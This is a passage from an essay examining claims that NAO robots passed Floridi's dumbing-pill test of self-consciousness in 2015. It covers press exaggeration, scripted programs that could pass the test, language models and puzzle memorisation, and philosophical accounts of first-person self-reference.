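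Some versions of the second claim would have ruined the puzzle, because a robot told that it had received the pill would have nothing to work out. The Independent wrote that the researchers told two of the robots this, and CNNMoney wrote that they told all three. In CNNMoney's version, R3 would have started with a false belief, and hearing itself speak would have contradicted it.

Reporters also changed the tester's question, which was "Which pill did you receive?" TechRadar and The Independent wrote that the tester asked which of the three robots could still speak, and Popular Science that the tester asked which two had received the pill. To answer either of these versions, a robot would have to pick itself out of a group, which may be why so many writers thought R3 had distinguished itself from the others. Digital Trends reported that "scientists" said R3 was aware of being a separate individual.

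SlashGear added that the group had preprogrammed only the knowledge about the dumbing pill. In fact, the group had also supplied the rules of inference and the assumptions for translating the tester's question.

The result was reported as a first, but similar headlines went back ten years. Discovery Channel's *Robot Demonstrates Self Awareness* (2005), a headline IFLScience repeated almost exactly, described a robot that recognised itself in a mirror 70 per cent of the time. Its builder, Junichi Takeno of Meiji University in Japan, hoped to reach 100 per cent and later reported success in *A Robot Succeeds in 100% Mirror Image Cognition*. He tested the robot with its own reflection and with a second robot of the same type that made the same movements.

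TechRadar had covered Takeno's work in *Self-aware robot may help restore lost limbs*. Gizmodo's *No, we didn't just create a self-aware robot* had already corrected a similar wave of stories about Nico, a Yale robot that used its reflection to work out where its arm was.

R3 was not the first robot to be called self-aware, though this doesn't show that the earlier ones were. R3 may still have been the first physical robot to pass Floridi's test. Bringsjord and colleagues make a claim of similar scope when they say that their engineering turns a theoretical possibility into an actual one.

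### What Bringsjord told reporters

Bringsjord's remarks to Vice fit the paper's disclaimer well. He imagined a self-driving car that kills someone, and investigators who look inside it and find that it "wanted to make a turn". He didn't think we could dismiss the problem by saying that the car has no real desires, because it has "the machine correlate" of one. Similarly, he said his group was making progress on "a logical and a mathematical correlate to self-consciousness", which is the formal structure the disclaimer describes. Vice also reported his view that machines may never be truly conscious.

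His email to The Christian Science Monitor is harder to reconcile with the disclaimer. He wrote that Floridi's challenge requires a robot to have "a form of genuine self-understanding", which implies that a robot that has met the challenge genuinely understands itself. The newspaper drew much the same conclusion, writing that the robot "has to know it has a self".

Bringsjord may have meant less than this. In the rest of his sentence he asks for a proof and for something in the robot that corresponds to the pronoun "I", and both are matters of structure. The newspaper also cut some words after "self-understanding" that might have qualified it. But "genuine" was an unfortunate choice, because in the disclaimer it describes the kind of consciousness a machine can't have.

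The Christian Science Monitor then marvelled that a robot "can learn in the moment". But R3 had only drawn a conclusion using rules it already had, without learning any new behaviour. In the same article, Bringsjord warns against AIs that "learn in mysterious fashion" and recommends formal logic instead.

The Robot Report makes the strongest claim, reporting that Bringsjord said the exercise proves robots can achieve some degree of self-awareness. It doesn't quote him directly, and its article is based on one from Phys.org, so it is weak evidence of what he said. It also reports that his team was not worried about questions of consciousness and wanted to build robots that behave in ways people might regard as conscious, which sounds much more like the paper.

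Bringsjord was more modest in The Independent, where he said that robots would become useful by passing many such tests and building up a repertoire of abilities. The newspaper also quoted John Sullins, a philosopher of technology at Sonoma State University, who thought the group was "barking up the right tree". Sullins was praising its method of taking a philosophical problem and engineering a robot to solve it, and did not say that R3 was self-aware. Popular Science found a line in Bringsjord's faculty biography saying that the human mind will always be superior to such machines, and SlashGear repeated this as "the good news".

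Bringsjord told Business Insider that other people should set the tests, because everyone would be sceptical if his group designed its own. Floridi had designed this one, although the group chose the premises and the form of the query. In Scienceline's *Coding consciousness* (2019), Bringsjord said there was no consensus on a standard, and that without one, self-awareness would be "in the eye of the beholder". He also said the mirror test was not good enough for machines, because humans and some animals recognise themselves innately, whereas a machine should have to reason. In 2015, however, his group had presented Cogito's success in the mirror test as progress on the same question.

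### How much of the exaggeration came from the group?

The group is largely responsible for the headline that a robot had passed a test of self-awareness. The paper's title, *Real Robots that Pass Human Tests of Self-Consciousness*, makes that claim, and the lab called its video *Self Consciousness with NAO Bots*. Bringsjord and colleagues put "self-conscious" in quotation marks when they introduce the physical robots in the text, but neither title has any. The disclaimer doesn't appear until the second page, and the abstract only hints at it by mentioning just structural requirements. Few reporters could have guessed from this that the lead author thought the robots had no self-consciousness.

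Reporters also took from Bringsjord the idea that Floridi had set roboticists a challenge. Business Insider wrote that "the Oxford professor's seemingly unattainable challenge has been met", and The Christian Science Monitor described an open challenge. Bringsjord had used the word "challenge" in the title of his 2010 article, *Meeting Floridi's challenge to artificial intelligence from the knowledge-game test for self-consciousness*. Floridi objected to the word that same year, but none of these reports mentions this.

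The inference that passing the test meant being self-aware was mostly the reporters' own, although the phrase "genuine self-understanding" encouraged it. Reporters were also mostly responsible for the altered question, the claims that the result was a first, and the quotation that nobody had given. At least one outlet, IFLScience, could have checked the paper. It had seen the paper by 17 July, as shown by its article, which ends with the group's remark that "myriad additional steps" remain. But IFLScience cut the middle of that sentence, where the group says its goal is to build morally competent robots, so the remaining steps appear to lead to self-awareness.

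## Could a few lines of code pass the test, and does that defeat it?

A program of five lines can do almost everything that the audience saw R3 do:

```
wait_until_someone_stops_talking()
say("I don't know.")
if microphone_picks_up_sound():
    wait(seconds=5)
    say("Sorry, I know now! I was not given a dumbing pill.")
```

Suppose all three NAO robots run this program. The tester taps their heads, which has no effect on the program, and asks which pill they received. All three robots try to say "I don't know", but only the robot with a working speaker makes a sound. Its microphone picks this up, and after a pause it corrects itself. If one more line made the robot raise its hand, and the program used R3's exact words, an observer could not tell its performance from R3's.

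The Robot Report called the test "extremely difficult for a robot" because the robot must understand the question, recognise its own voice, remember what the tester asked and answer appropriately. The short program does none of the first three. It would give the same reply to "What time is it?", and it treats any noise after its first answer as its own voice.

The muted robots would therefore mistake R3's voice for their own and reach the wrong conclusion, although nobody would hear it. The programmer could even delete the microphone check. Nobody can say aloud "I have taken no pill that stops me speaking" and be wrong, so a robot that always says it will never give a wrong answer that the tester can hear. A prisoner who noticed this could announce that his tablet was harmless without first saying "I don't know", but to notice it he would need much the same reasoning that the game is supposed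 to draw out.

The tester therefore learns very little from the right answer and needs to know how the player reached it. A commenter made this point about an earlier robot in the LessWrong discussion *Yale creates first self aware robot*. The commenter wrote that the mirror test is a test of behaviour, whereas self-awareness is a cognitive capacity, so one has to examine how the program produced the behaviour.

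### What the theorem prover adds

R3 had a proof, so anyone who doubts its conclusion can check the reasoning line by line. If the conclusion is false, at least one of the premises must be false too. The short program contains no reasoning to check, because the programmer did the reasoning before writing it. If the program output R3's words, including the claim to have proved its answer, that claim would be false.

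The prover can also answer other questions from the same premises. The formula about silence applies to any robot, any moment after the pill and anything the robot might say. Somebody who typed the questions as formulas could therefore ask R3:

- Did you take a placebo? (Yes, because R3 knew that it would take one kind or the other.)
- R1 has just said "hello". Did R1 take a dumbing pill earlier? (No, once R3's store contains the fact that R1 spoke.)
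- If R2 takes a dumbing pill now, will it speak a moment later? (No.)

The short program would need a new line for each of these, and the programmer would have to work out each answer in advance. The audience in 2015 could not see this difference between the two systems because the tester asked only one question.

### Floridi's reply: one game or a whole type of game

Floridi foresaw programs like this. While discussing the game with the deafening drink, he wrote that engineers could build the right answers into a machine, but that this would be only an "ad hoc and brittle trick". He distinguished winning a type of game from winning a single token, or instance, of it. Someone who has memorised the winner's moves from one chess match can win that match again if the opponent repeats the losing moves, but cannot play chess. Floridi did not repeat the remark for the tablet game, but it applies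 there too, and it fits his later demand that a candidate pass regularly.

The five-line program is certainly brittle. Floridi's own variant, in which the tablets paralyse the arms and players can reply only by raising them, is enough to defeat it. But a programmer can easily make it more general:

```
wait_until_someone_stops_talking()
attempt(reply)
if sensed(reply):
    announce("My pill did not stop me from doing that.")
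```

Here `reply` can stand for speaking, raising an arm or flashing a lamp, and `announce` uses the same channel. This program wins every version of the game in which the bad pill blocks the player's reply. Those versions form a type of game, though a narrow one, and the program wins it without reasoning.

Floridi had a much wider type of question in mind. He assumed that humans and zombies could deal with an open-ended range of self-answering questions. A program that did the same would have to read a description of a new pill and work out what it prevents, and it would be odd to call that a trick. Floridi does not say where, between the five-line program and this one, the trick becomes an ability. He dismisses trying to keep up with ever more elaborate programs as a "boring" game of catch me if you can.

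A bigger problem with using this reply to save the tablet game is that Floridi's zombies are not brittle. If the claim is that a player must recognise itself as the speaker to win even once, then a five-line program that wins once is a counterexample. If a player has to win across a wide range of versions, the program fails, but a player that succeeds may only be intelligent, which Floridi allows zombies to be.

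### Bringsjord's reply: show the proof

Bringsjord and colleagues have their tester insist on a proof. The five-line program doesn't give one, but a sixth line would fix that. The facts are the same every time a robot wins, and so is the proof. The programmer could store its six steps as text and have the robot display them with its answer.

An examiner would find nothing wrong with this proof, but a student can also write out a correct proof of Pythagoras's theorem from memory without understanding it. The examiner can catch the student by asking for a proof of a related theorem that was not on the syllabus. Similarly, demanding a proof from a robot is useful as long as the tester also asks questions that the programmer did not expect.

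A proof doesn't show that its premises are true. An examiner who checks all six steps still has to trust that R3 itself spoke, and has checked only the part that Floridi thought a zombie could do.

### Excluding machines built to pass

Philosophers call this the gaming problem, and it affects many tests of consciousness besides Floridi's. One example is trace conditioning, in which an animal learns that one stimulus predicts another despite a time gap between them. Some forms of this learning seem to require consciousness in humans, so researchers have proposed it as a sign of consciousness in animals. But an engineer could reproduce it with a short memory and a few if-then rules, and nobody would think the result was conscious.

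Some defenders of such tests respond by restricting which machines may take them. They argue that a pass is good evidence only if it does not result from a design that fits that particular test. They compare this to how scientists judge theories. If a physicist adds an assumption to a theory just to match a known measurement, the match does little to support the theory, while a correct prediction of a new measurement usually counts for more. Similarly, when engineers build a robot to pass a test, their work explains why it passes, without any need to suppose that it is conscious. Consciousness becomes a more serious explanation if a robot built for some other purpose passes unexpectedly.

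There is no exact definition of a machine tailored to a test, but several signs point to one:

- Its builders set out to pass the test.
- It has knowledge, behaviour or training that helps with the test and is of little other use.
- Nobody would have had any reason to think it might be conscious if it had not passed.

A machine's success counts for more if it surprised the builders, or if they built the machine before the test existed. But the machine itself matters more than its builders' intentions, so two identical machines deserve the same verdict, even if only one builder had heard of the test. The verdict can also be a matter of degree.

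The NAO robots show all three signs. The group set out to pass Floridi's test. The robots' starting knowledge was about dumbing pills and silence, and included a rule the group had shaped for this example. Bringsjord didn't think the robots were self-conscious even after they passed.

The theorem prover counts somewhat in the robots' favour because it is a general tool. Bringsjord and colleagues note that they had used it in earlier work on describing scenes in a simulator. But the robots could not have passed the test if the prover had not been given premises about the pills. They are less narrowly tailored than the five-line program, but their success is still very weak evidence of self-consciousness.

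Bringsjord agrees with this conclusion. But it limits what anyone could learn about consciousness from Psychometric AI, his programme of building machines to pass chosen tests, because a pass is the weakest evidence when the machine was built to pass. If the robots have some of the logical structure of self-consciousness, as the group claims, we can find this out by reading their formulas, and watching them pass the test adds little.

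Excluding tailored machines rules out the five-line program, but a general-purpose machine could still win the pill game by reasoning well, without being self-conscious. The defenders of this approach prefer tests that are harder to pass without consciousness. One such test uses several abilities that work better in humans when they consciously see an image. The researcher shows the machine an image and immediately follows it with a second, which in humans can keep the first from reaching consciousness, and checks whether the abilities weaken together. It would be a strange coincidence for a machine without consciousness to show the same pattern, unless somebody had designed it to. The pill game involves only one short inference, so it can't reveal a pattern of this kind.

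### Four changes that make the game harder

If a tester suspected a script, they could change the game without warning the programmers. The four changes below affect the two systems differently. The last column assumes that someone who knows DCEC* rewrites the robots' formulas by hand.

| Change | Five-line program | The 2015 robots as demonstrated | The 2015 robots with new formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
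| The pill causes a different disability | fails | fail | could pass |
| The tester mutes R3 and plays a recording of its voice | reaches a false conclusion | depends on how R3 recognised its voice | no better, because the problem is in the hearing |
| The pill takes ten minutes to work | answers too soon | answer too soon | could avoid the mistake |
| The tester words the question differently | passes | may fail | could pass |

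Suppose the tester announces at the start that two of the pills lock the arms, and that the players may reply only by raising an arm. A human player would adjust at once. The five-line program would still give its answer about dumbing pills. The 2015 robots' prover would have no premise about arms, so it could not prove anything useful. A person could supply one by changing the formula about silence, but then the person would have done the adjusting. The language system the group planned to add might have let the robots learn the new rule from the announcement, but they would also have needed a program to raise an arm in reply and detect that it had moved.

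A recording of R3's voice, played while R3's speaker is off, would fool the five-line program, but only someone reading the program's messages on a screen would know it had been fooled.

The 2015 system might have done no better. The formula that the simulated R3 received did not account for the possibility of a convincing imitation of its voice. If the physical robot stored the same formula after hearing a recording, the prover would produce a valid proof of a false conclusion.

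R3 could protect itself against a recording made beforehand by including an unpredictable word in its reply and listening for it, since the recording would probably not contain that word. But a programmer could add the same protection to the five-line program with a couple of extra lines. Playing a recording is therefore a good way to check a robot's hearing, but not to determine whether the robot is reasoning or following a script.

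If the dumbing pill takes ten minutes to work, all three robots can speak at first. The short program would make each of them announce that it had not received a dumbing pill, and this time the tester would hear the two wrong answers.

The 2015 robots would make the same mistake, because their formula implies that a robot does not speak at any time `tk ≥ ti`, where `ti` is when it takes the pill. For the delayed pill, the condition should be `tk ≥ ti + 10`, with time in minutes. The prover would then correctly find no proof after R3's first answer, because a robot that speaks one minute after taking the pill could have taken either kind.

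R3 would also need a clock, since the group's five moments have an order but no durations. After ten minutes it could find the answer by speaking again, if its program made another attempt. Of the four changes, this one exposes a script best, because the correct response at first is to keep saying "I don't know", whereas the short program always goes on to correct itself.

The five-line program works best with changes to the question's wording, because its answer doesn't depend on the words. It gives a suitable answer to "What was in your pill?" or "Did you get a bad one?" It fails only when the tester asks about something else, such as which pill R1 received.

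The 2015 system tried to interpret the question, so it could misinterpret it. Bringsjord and colleagues didn't limit the vocabulary because their application was simple, but they expected to need a restricted form of English for more complicated systems. "Can you still talk?" would be difficult for the 2015 system because the question doesn't mention receiving or swallowing anything. R3 would store the relevant fact as soon as it had spoken, but the translation program might not produce a formula that used it. To expose the short program, a tester should therefore change what the question is about, not just its wording.

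### Language models that may have seen the answer

Current language models can handle changes like these when someone describes them in ordinary English. Nobody built the models for the pill game, so they don't look tailored to it as the NAO robots do. But their training text may well include Floridi's article, the 2015 paper and some of the press coverage, so a model that gives the right answer may be repeating that text.

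The same problem affects tests that rely on what a machine says about consciousness. *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023) discusses a test by the philosopher Susan Schneider and the physicist Ed Turner, in which a system provides some evidence that it is conscious by compellingly describing the features of consciousness. The test works only if the system has not been trained on such descriptions, and ordinary language models have. Their direct reports of being conscious are also weak evidence, because a user can easily get a model to report the opposite.

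It is hard to train a model that knows enough to understand the question but not enough to work out the expected answer without being conscious. For the pill game, removing Floridi's article from the training text would not be enough, because the solution depends on the ordinary fact that people who cannot speak do not speak. A model that used this fact to find the answer would have reasoned, but it would still be unclear whether such reasoning requires a self.

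Inferring consciousness from the ability to do something difficult is risky, as an earlier argument based on the knowledge game shows. Gobbo and Benini (2013), in *Why zombies can't write significant source code*, argued that agents without consciousness could not be real programmers, because only humans find creative and unpredictable solutions to programming problems. Language models now write large working programs, and could certainly write the five-line one. Anyone who still accepts the argument has to say either that the models are conscious or that none of their programs is "significant". More plausibly, programming never required consciousness.

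### Remembering a puzzle or reasoning about it

Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (2026), in *Beyond Memorization*, asked whether language models reason about puzzles like the wise-men puzzle or rely on familiar ones. They think the usual contrast between memory and reasoning is too simple, because a model that has never seen a particular puzzle may still recognise it as a variant of one it knows and apply the known solution. They call this pattern-based reasoning, and treat memorisation as its extreme case. In what they call epistemic reasoning, the model works out the answer from what each player can see and has said.

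The study varied two things, the first of which was the story. Three stories were classics: the muddy children, the wise men, and a puzzle about islanders who don't know their own eye colour. The researchers invented the other four, about a safety inspection, a health screening, a singing contest and an Olympic qualifying round.

In the Olympic story, a coach gives each of ten gymnasts a list showing which of the others reached the final, and announces that at least one gymnast did. The coach then asks repeatedly whether they know their own result. In one example, the model plays a gymnast whose list shows one finalist. That finalist knew her result in the first round, which was possible only if her own list showed no finalists, so the model should answer that it did not reach the final.

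They also varied who could see whom. In the symmetric puzzles, each player sees everyone else, as in the classic versions, and a simple formula gives the solution. If the announcement is that at least *q* players have some feature, and *k* players have it, those *k* players first know this in round *k* − *q* + 1, and the others learn their status one round later. In the asymmetric puzzles, each player sees only a random selection of the others. The formula doesn't work there, so the model has to track which possibilities each answer rules out.

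The researchers wrote 100 puzzles for each story in each of the two forms, making 1,400 in all. They always questioned the model in the first round in which its character could know the answer. "I don't know" was therefore never correct, and the model could not succeed by repeating its character's earlier answers.

They tested nine models. Five of them (GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Claude Opus 4.6, Mistral Small and OLMo 3) scored between 46 and 52 per cent on the symmetric muddy-children puzzles, no better than guessing, and the researchers left them out of the main analysis. The instructions were to give the answer first and the explanation afterwards, which may have contributed to these scores. A model that did no reasoning before it began to write would have had to guess.

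The other four models' scores are below. The measure, macro F1, averages how well a model identifies the "yes" cases and the "no" cases. A perfect score is 1, and tossing a coin would give about 0.5.

| Model | Classic story, symmetric | New story, symmetric | Classic story, asymmetric | New story, asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 235B (thinking) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
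| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

New stories made little difference in the symmetric puzzles, so the models were not just recalling texts about muddy children. All four did much worse on the asymmetric puzzles. The lowest scores were well below what coin-tossing would give, probably because the models often answered "I don't know".

Gabay and colleagues conclude that the models' success seems to depend on reducing a puzzle to a familiar structure. The researchers acknowledge that the asymmetric puzzles are also harder, so the fall in scores is not conclusive evidence for this. Even a person reasoning carefully would make more mistakes on them.

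Comparing the stories is more informative, because they differ in setting but not in logic. In the asymmetric puzzles, GPT-5 did better with the new stories, and the researchers suggest that the classic ones triggered misleading associations. GPT-5-nano did better with the classic stories, which suggests that it relied more on recognising them. A model that reasoned only from the facts in each puzzle should have done equally well with both. Much stronger models have since replaced these four, so the scores do not show what current language models can do.

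The researchers wrote a short program to mark the answers. In the asymmetric puzzles, the announcement is always that at least eight of the ten players have the feature, which leaves 56 possible arrangements. The program starts with these and removes the ones that conflict with the players' answers in each round. By design, it gets every puzzle right. In Floridi's terms, it wins the type and not just one token. Yet it is as purpose-built as the five-line program, and nobody would call it conscious.

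The study did not include the pill game, but it suggests how to adapt the game for a model that may have read about it. Replacing the pills with, say, broken telephones would probably not be enough, because capable models already recognise a puzzle when only its story has changed. It would be better to change who can hear whom, for example by having ten players, muting some of them and letting each hear only a few of the others. This would make the answer harder to remember, but the players would have to reason mainly about what the others had heard, as in the hat puzzle, which any good reasoner can win. The game would then be a weaker test of whether a player recognises its own voice.

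## Does passing require a self, or only a record of having spoken?

Responsible Intelligent Systems, the Utrecht research project that called the press coverage a gross exaggeration, also explained in July 2015 why the robots' performance fell short of self-consciousness. The robots needed only simple, well-known logic and a memory of what they had said. The project accepted that an agent probably has to observe itself in some way to be self-conscious, but denied that this is enough. It also didn't consider remembering one's own words a very relevant kind of self-observation. Even robots that could watch and evaluate their own reasoning would, in its view, have met only a necessary condition.

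An office printer logs every page it prints. A program could use the log to prove that the printer had ink at ten o'clock, because it printed a page then and cannot print without ink. This proof has much the same form as R3's, but nobody would call the printer self-conscious.

Floridi could reply that the printer only has a record about a printer, whereas a player in his game has to know that the voice he heard was his own. The Utrecht criticism does not address this, because a robot that remembers what it said has already attributed the words to the right speaker. To compare R3 with the printer, we need to know what makes a record first-personal and how R3 came to have one.

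### The shopper with the torn sack

The standard example is John Perry's story in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979). He followed a trail of sugar around a tall supermarket counter, pushing his trolley and looking for the shopper with the torn sack. The trail grew thicker with every lap. Eventually he realised that he was that shopper, so he stopped and rearranged the sack in his trolley.

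He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. That belief was true and was about him, but he stopped only when he came to believe "I am making a mess".

Perry argues that no other way of picking him out can replace the "I". If he had learned that John Perry was making a mess, he would have stopped only if he also believed that he was John Perry. Learning that de Gaulle was making a mess would also have stopped him, if he had believed that he was de Gaulle. A description would not have been enough either, because he could have learned that the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway west of the Mississippi was spilling sugar and kept walking, without realizing that he was that philosopher.

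Seeing himself might not have helped either. In another version of the story, mirrors at the ends of the counter show him a man with a leaking sack. He points and says, "He is making a mess." His belief about the man is true, but he doesn't realize he is looking at himself, so he speeds up to catch the man.

Indexicals are words like "I", "here" and "now", which refer to different things depending on who uses them, where and when. Perry calls "I" an essential indexical because we can't explain what he did without it. He separates what people believe from the state they are in when they believe it. Everyone who is ready to say "I am making a mess" is in the same state, which leads each of them to look in their own trolley, although each has a belief about a different person.

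The robots could have had the same problem as the shopper. If R1, R2 and R3 all store the fact that R3 said "I don't know", any of them can infer that R3 did not take a dumbing pill. But R3 has a reason to correct its own answer only if it knows that it is R3. By contrast, "I said 'I don't know'" is true in R3's store but would be false in R1's.

DCEC* can express both facts:

`K(R3, t4, happens(action(R3, S(R3, t4, "I don't know")), t4))`

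`K(I, t4, happens(action(I*, S(I*, t4, "I don't know")), t4))`

The upper formula means that R3 knows that R3 spoke, which could be true even if R3 did not know that it was R3. The group gave the simulated robot the lower formula, in which `I*` means that the robot knows that it itself spoke.

Bringsjord and colleagues cite Perry to justify their theorem that keeps first-person beliefs separate from formulas about named individuals. They explain this requirement by saying that people can have beliefs about themselves without any bodily sensations. Perry's article is about explaining behaviour, not bodily sensations, but it supports the separation, because a shopper who had forgotten his name could still think "I am making a mess".

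As worded, the theorem is too strong. It would rule out any proof that R3 spoke once R3 believed "I spoke", but R3's own proof has to establish that R3 spoke. The intended claim is presumably that the first-person belief is not enough by itself.

### Who told the robot that it was R3?

R3's proof also needed the premise that the robot knew it was R3, because its record is about "I" and the query is about R3. Without that premise, the robot knows that it has just spoken and can infer that it did not take a dumbing pill. But for all it knows, it is R1, and R3 is a silent robot that did take one.

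The robot did not work out during the test that it was R3. In the simulation, Bringsjord and colleagues assigned the label R3 to PAGI Guy, and the program must have connected that label to `I*` for the proof to succeed. In the physical run, the program that translated the tester's question into a formula replaced "you" with R3, the label for the listening robot. In the robot's last sentence, R3 then had to become "I" again, as in "I was not given a dumbing pill".

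In the simulation, the designers supplied the self-identification at each stage. They chose a first-person formula for the speech and a label for the robot, and they connected the two. This would matter little in most robots, but Floridi had made self-identification the point of the test. He writes that players who fail "do not know that it is themselves that they are hearing talking".

The first-person formula wasn't necessary. If the program had stored the upper formula instead, "R3 said 'I don't know'", the prover would have reached its conclusion without using the fact that `I*` was R3. The robot would still have passed, even though it would have been in the position of Floridi's zombie Z, which does not know that it is Z.

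Conversely, a self-conscious player could fail. Suppose a woman with amnesia plays as R3, but nobody has told her that she is R3. Once she has said "I don't know", she can tell that she didn't take a dumbing pill, but she can't say whether R3 took one. She would therefore win Floridi's game, because the guard asks about "you", but she couldn't answer the query that the group typed, because it asks about R3.

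The query requires a record that R3 spoke, but not a first-person belief. Peveler and colleagues later cited the 2015 work as evidence that researchers had implemented cognitive self-consciousness. The formulas support the narrower claim that the group had a notation for first-person beliefs and could include such a belief in a working proof.

If the question were asked in the first person, the `I*` would matter, because "R3 spoke" would no longer be enough to answer it. But the simulated robot's program would still give it "I spoke", so it would not have to hear a voice and recognise it as its own.

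### Why a built-in link may be legitimate

The best defence of the robots is that nobody works out from scratch that they are themselves. Suppose you tried to infer from the speaker's green coat that you are the speaker. You would also need to know that you are wearing a green coat, which is already a first-person belief. Inferring that would require another first-person belief, and so on. Some connection between an agent and its thoughts about itself must exist before any inference starts, so it seems unfair to fault R3's designers for providing one.

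Millikan's theory in *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* (2021, expanded from a 1990 article) suits this defence. She agrees with Perry that thoughts about oneself have a special role in action, but denies that the "I" in them is an indexical. Someone who gets a postcard that reads "I am leaving for a few days in Rome" has to find out who wrote it to know who is leaving. People don't have to find out who is thinking their own "I" thoughts to know whom those thoughts are about.

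Ruth Millikan compares the inner "I" to a proper name, and writes her own as @RM. It differs from other names because it is connected to her abilities. It stands for the one person whose body she knows how to move directly. If she thought of "Ruth Millikan" without realising that she was that person, that name would not have the same connection.

Millikan suspects that most of our thoughts about what to do don't need to refer to us. A honeybee's dance shows other bees the direction of nectar relative to the hive and the sun, but no part of the dance stands for the hive, because the dance never gives directions from anywhere else. Similarly, my intentions guide only my own actions, so they don't have to specify whose actions they are.

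If she is right, a designer who connects the name R3 to one robot's body is not faking self-reference, because self-reference works the same way in people. A robot's log of its own speech wouldn't need an `I*` either, as long as only that robot's speech could get into the log.

But her theory also sets a standard that R3 barely meets, because the self-name has to be connected to what the agent can do. The physical robot did speak when it proved something about R3, but that connection consisted of one prepared question and one prepared reply. In the simulation, a person could presumably have typed a provable formula about R1 instead, and nothing in the group's description suggests that PAGI Guy would have reacted differently. The shopper, by contrast, goes looking for the other person when he learns that someone else is spilling sugar, and stops when he learns that he is spilling it himself.

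Philosophers still disagree about whether "I" is special. In *The Inessential Indexical* (2013), Cappelen and Dever argued that "the entire topic is an illusion". *Some comments on Revisiting the Essential Indexical* calls Perry's answer to them devastating, and in *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022), Perry maintains that some indexicals are essential in the sense he originally meant. Floridi's argument depends on Perry's view being right, or at least Millikan's. If believing "I spoke" were no different from believing "A spoke", his zombies would have no difficulty with the tablet game.

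The defence can also appeal to biology. When people speak, the motor system predicts what their voice will sound like. According to *Corollary Discharge Provides the Sensory Content of Inner Speech*, the brain normally uses this prediction to filter out sounds the speaker has caused, which keeps them separate from other sounds. Technology Networks reports that a study traced the circuit in people with epilepsy by recording signals in a motor area and a hearing area. Faults in this circuit may explain why some people with schizophrenia hear voices.

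People are built to tag their own speech as theirs, much as R3 was. But the human tag depends on predicting a particular sound, and it can be wrong. The simulated R3 received its tag without any check on whether it had made a sound. The physical R3 may have used a mechanism closer to the human one, depending on how it recognised its voice.

### Whose voice did the muted robots hear?

R1 and R2 were sitting beside R3 and could presumably hear it say "I don't know". Each had just tried to say the same words. All three were NAO robots, so unless Bringsjord and colleagues had given them different voices, R3 sounded just as R1 and R2 would have. For them, R3 was the convincing sound-alike that the group allows for.

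"Real Robots that Pass Human Tests of Self-Consciousness" does not explain what kept R1 and R2 from concluding that they had spoken. Perhaps nothing did, since both robots were muted and nobody could have heard them make the mistake.

Don Perlis of the University of Maryland and his colleagues ran into a similar problem by accident. *Who's Talking?* (Brody, Perlis and Shamwell, 2015) describes a robot called Alice, which they had programmed to respond to any sentence containing the name "Julia". Alice would point to another robot, Julia, and say "I see Julia and I am pointing at her". It kept repeating this every few seconds because it heard its own sentence and took it for a command.

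Brody and colleagues point out that Alice can't rely only on remembering what it said, because if a person later says the same sentence, Alice should treat it as a new command. The robot needs to know who is speaking now. This is also a problem for the Utrecht description of the pill test, in which the robots only have to remember their words, because a muted robot remembers the words it tried to say and then hears another robot say them.

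Their solution imitates the human mechanism. When Alice starts to speak, it keeps a copy of the sound file it is sending to its speaker and compares this with what its microphone picks up. To see whether the comparison could work, they took the sentence "Hello, human. I'm very pleased to meet you" and compared its file with noisy recordings of four sentences:

- The same sentence was a poor match because of the noise, but still much better than the last two.
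- "Hello, human. I'm very cheesed to meet you" scored slightly higher than the correct sentence.
- "Hello, Hugh. I meet you" scored low.
- "This is entirely different" scored about as low.

Alice could therefore tell when it heard a clearly different sentence, but not when one word had changed. The test was tiny and did not include another speaker saying the same sentence at the same time, which is what R1 and R2 heard.

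Brody and colleagues criticise Bringsjord's robots for seeming to rely on the equivalent of a name tag, which somebody can misplace, misread or copy. A follow-up paper, *Reasoning with Grounded Self-Symbols for Human-Robot Interaction* (Brody, Barham and colleagues, 2016), says that his system seemed to use outward signs of its speech instead of its knowledge that it had started to speak. A robot that relies on the sound of its voice will fail if its speaker deteriorates, if it hears a recording, or if its fellow robots use the same speech software.

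The criticism applies to the physical run, where the group mentions only that R3 heard itself, but not to the simulation, where the record came from the program that started the speech, without any external input.

By 2016 the Maryland robot could also reason about the comparison between what it was saying and what it heard. While it spoke, it stored a note of what it was saying. If it heard a command that it wasn't saying itself, it obeyed. If it was speaking and heard nothing, it asked, "Is my microphone muted?" A robot like this could begin to suspect that it had taken a dumbing pill, which the 2015 robots could not do. But it might still be fooled if another robot said the same words at the same moment.

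A robot can also learn which events it is causing. Gold and Scassellati, in *A Bayesian Robot That Distinguishes “Self” from “Other”*, had a humanoid robot watch its arm move for four minutes and learn how the motion it saw related to its motor activity. It then classified its reflection in a mirror as "self" and people as "animate others". The designers chose the two categories, but the robot learned what belonged in "self". Cogito, the Rensselaer robot that passed the mirror test, was instead given a rule for recognising its reflection.

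### What a control would look like

The table shows four of the ways R3 could have decided that it had spoken, and what a robot using each would conclude in three situations.

| How the robot decides that it spoke | Muted, while another robot says the same words | Working speaker, but covered microphone | Muted, and another robot says the words a minute later |
|---|---|---|---|
| It notes that it sent the sentence to its speaker | wrongly concludes that it spoke | correctly concludes that it spoke | wrongly concludes that it spoke, before the other robot says anything |
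| It counts any "I don't know" that it hears | wrongly concludes that it spoke | does not notice that it spoke | wrongly concludes that it spoke |
| It recognises the sound of its voice | wrongly concludes that it spoke, if the voices are alike | does not notice that it spoke | wrongly concludes that it spoke, if the voices are alike |
| It compares what it is saying with what it hears at that moment | wrongly concludes that it spoke, if the voices and timing match | does not notice that it spoke | correctly concludes that it did not speak |

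With a working speaker and microphone, all four methods give the right answer, so R3's success doesn't show which one it used. Recognising its own voice is only one possibility, although Popular Science assumed that each robot had to do so.

R1 and R2 were in the first of these situations during the demonstration. The group could have checked them without running anything new, by reading their stored formulas after R3 had spoken. If R1's store contained the formula meaning "I said 'I don't know'", R1 had made a mistake about itself, and R3 had probably been right only because its speaker was on. If the formula was missing although R1 could hear R3, R1 had used neither of the first two methods. It had either noticed a difference in the robots' voices or timing, or relied on a sign that is not in the table. Bringsjord and colleagues mention one possible sign, the vibration of a robot's own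 body as it speaks.

The next step would be to cover R3's microphone. If R3 still corrected itself, it would not have needed to hear anything, so hearing itself speak would not explain its answer. Questioning the robots a minute apart would then help to distinguish a robot that compares its speech with what it hears from one that only recognises a familiar voice.

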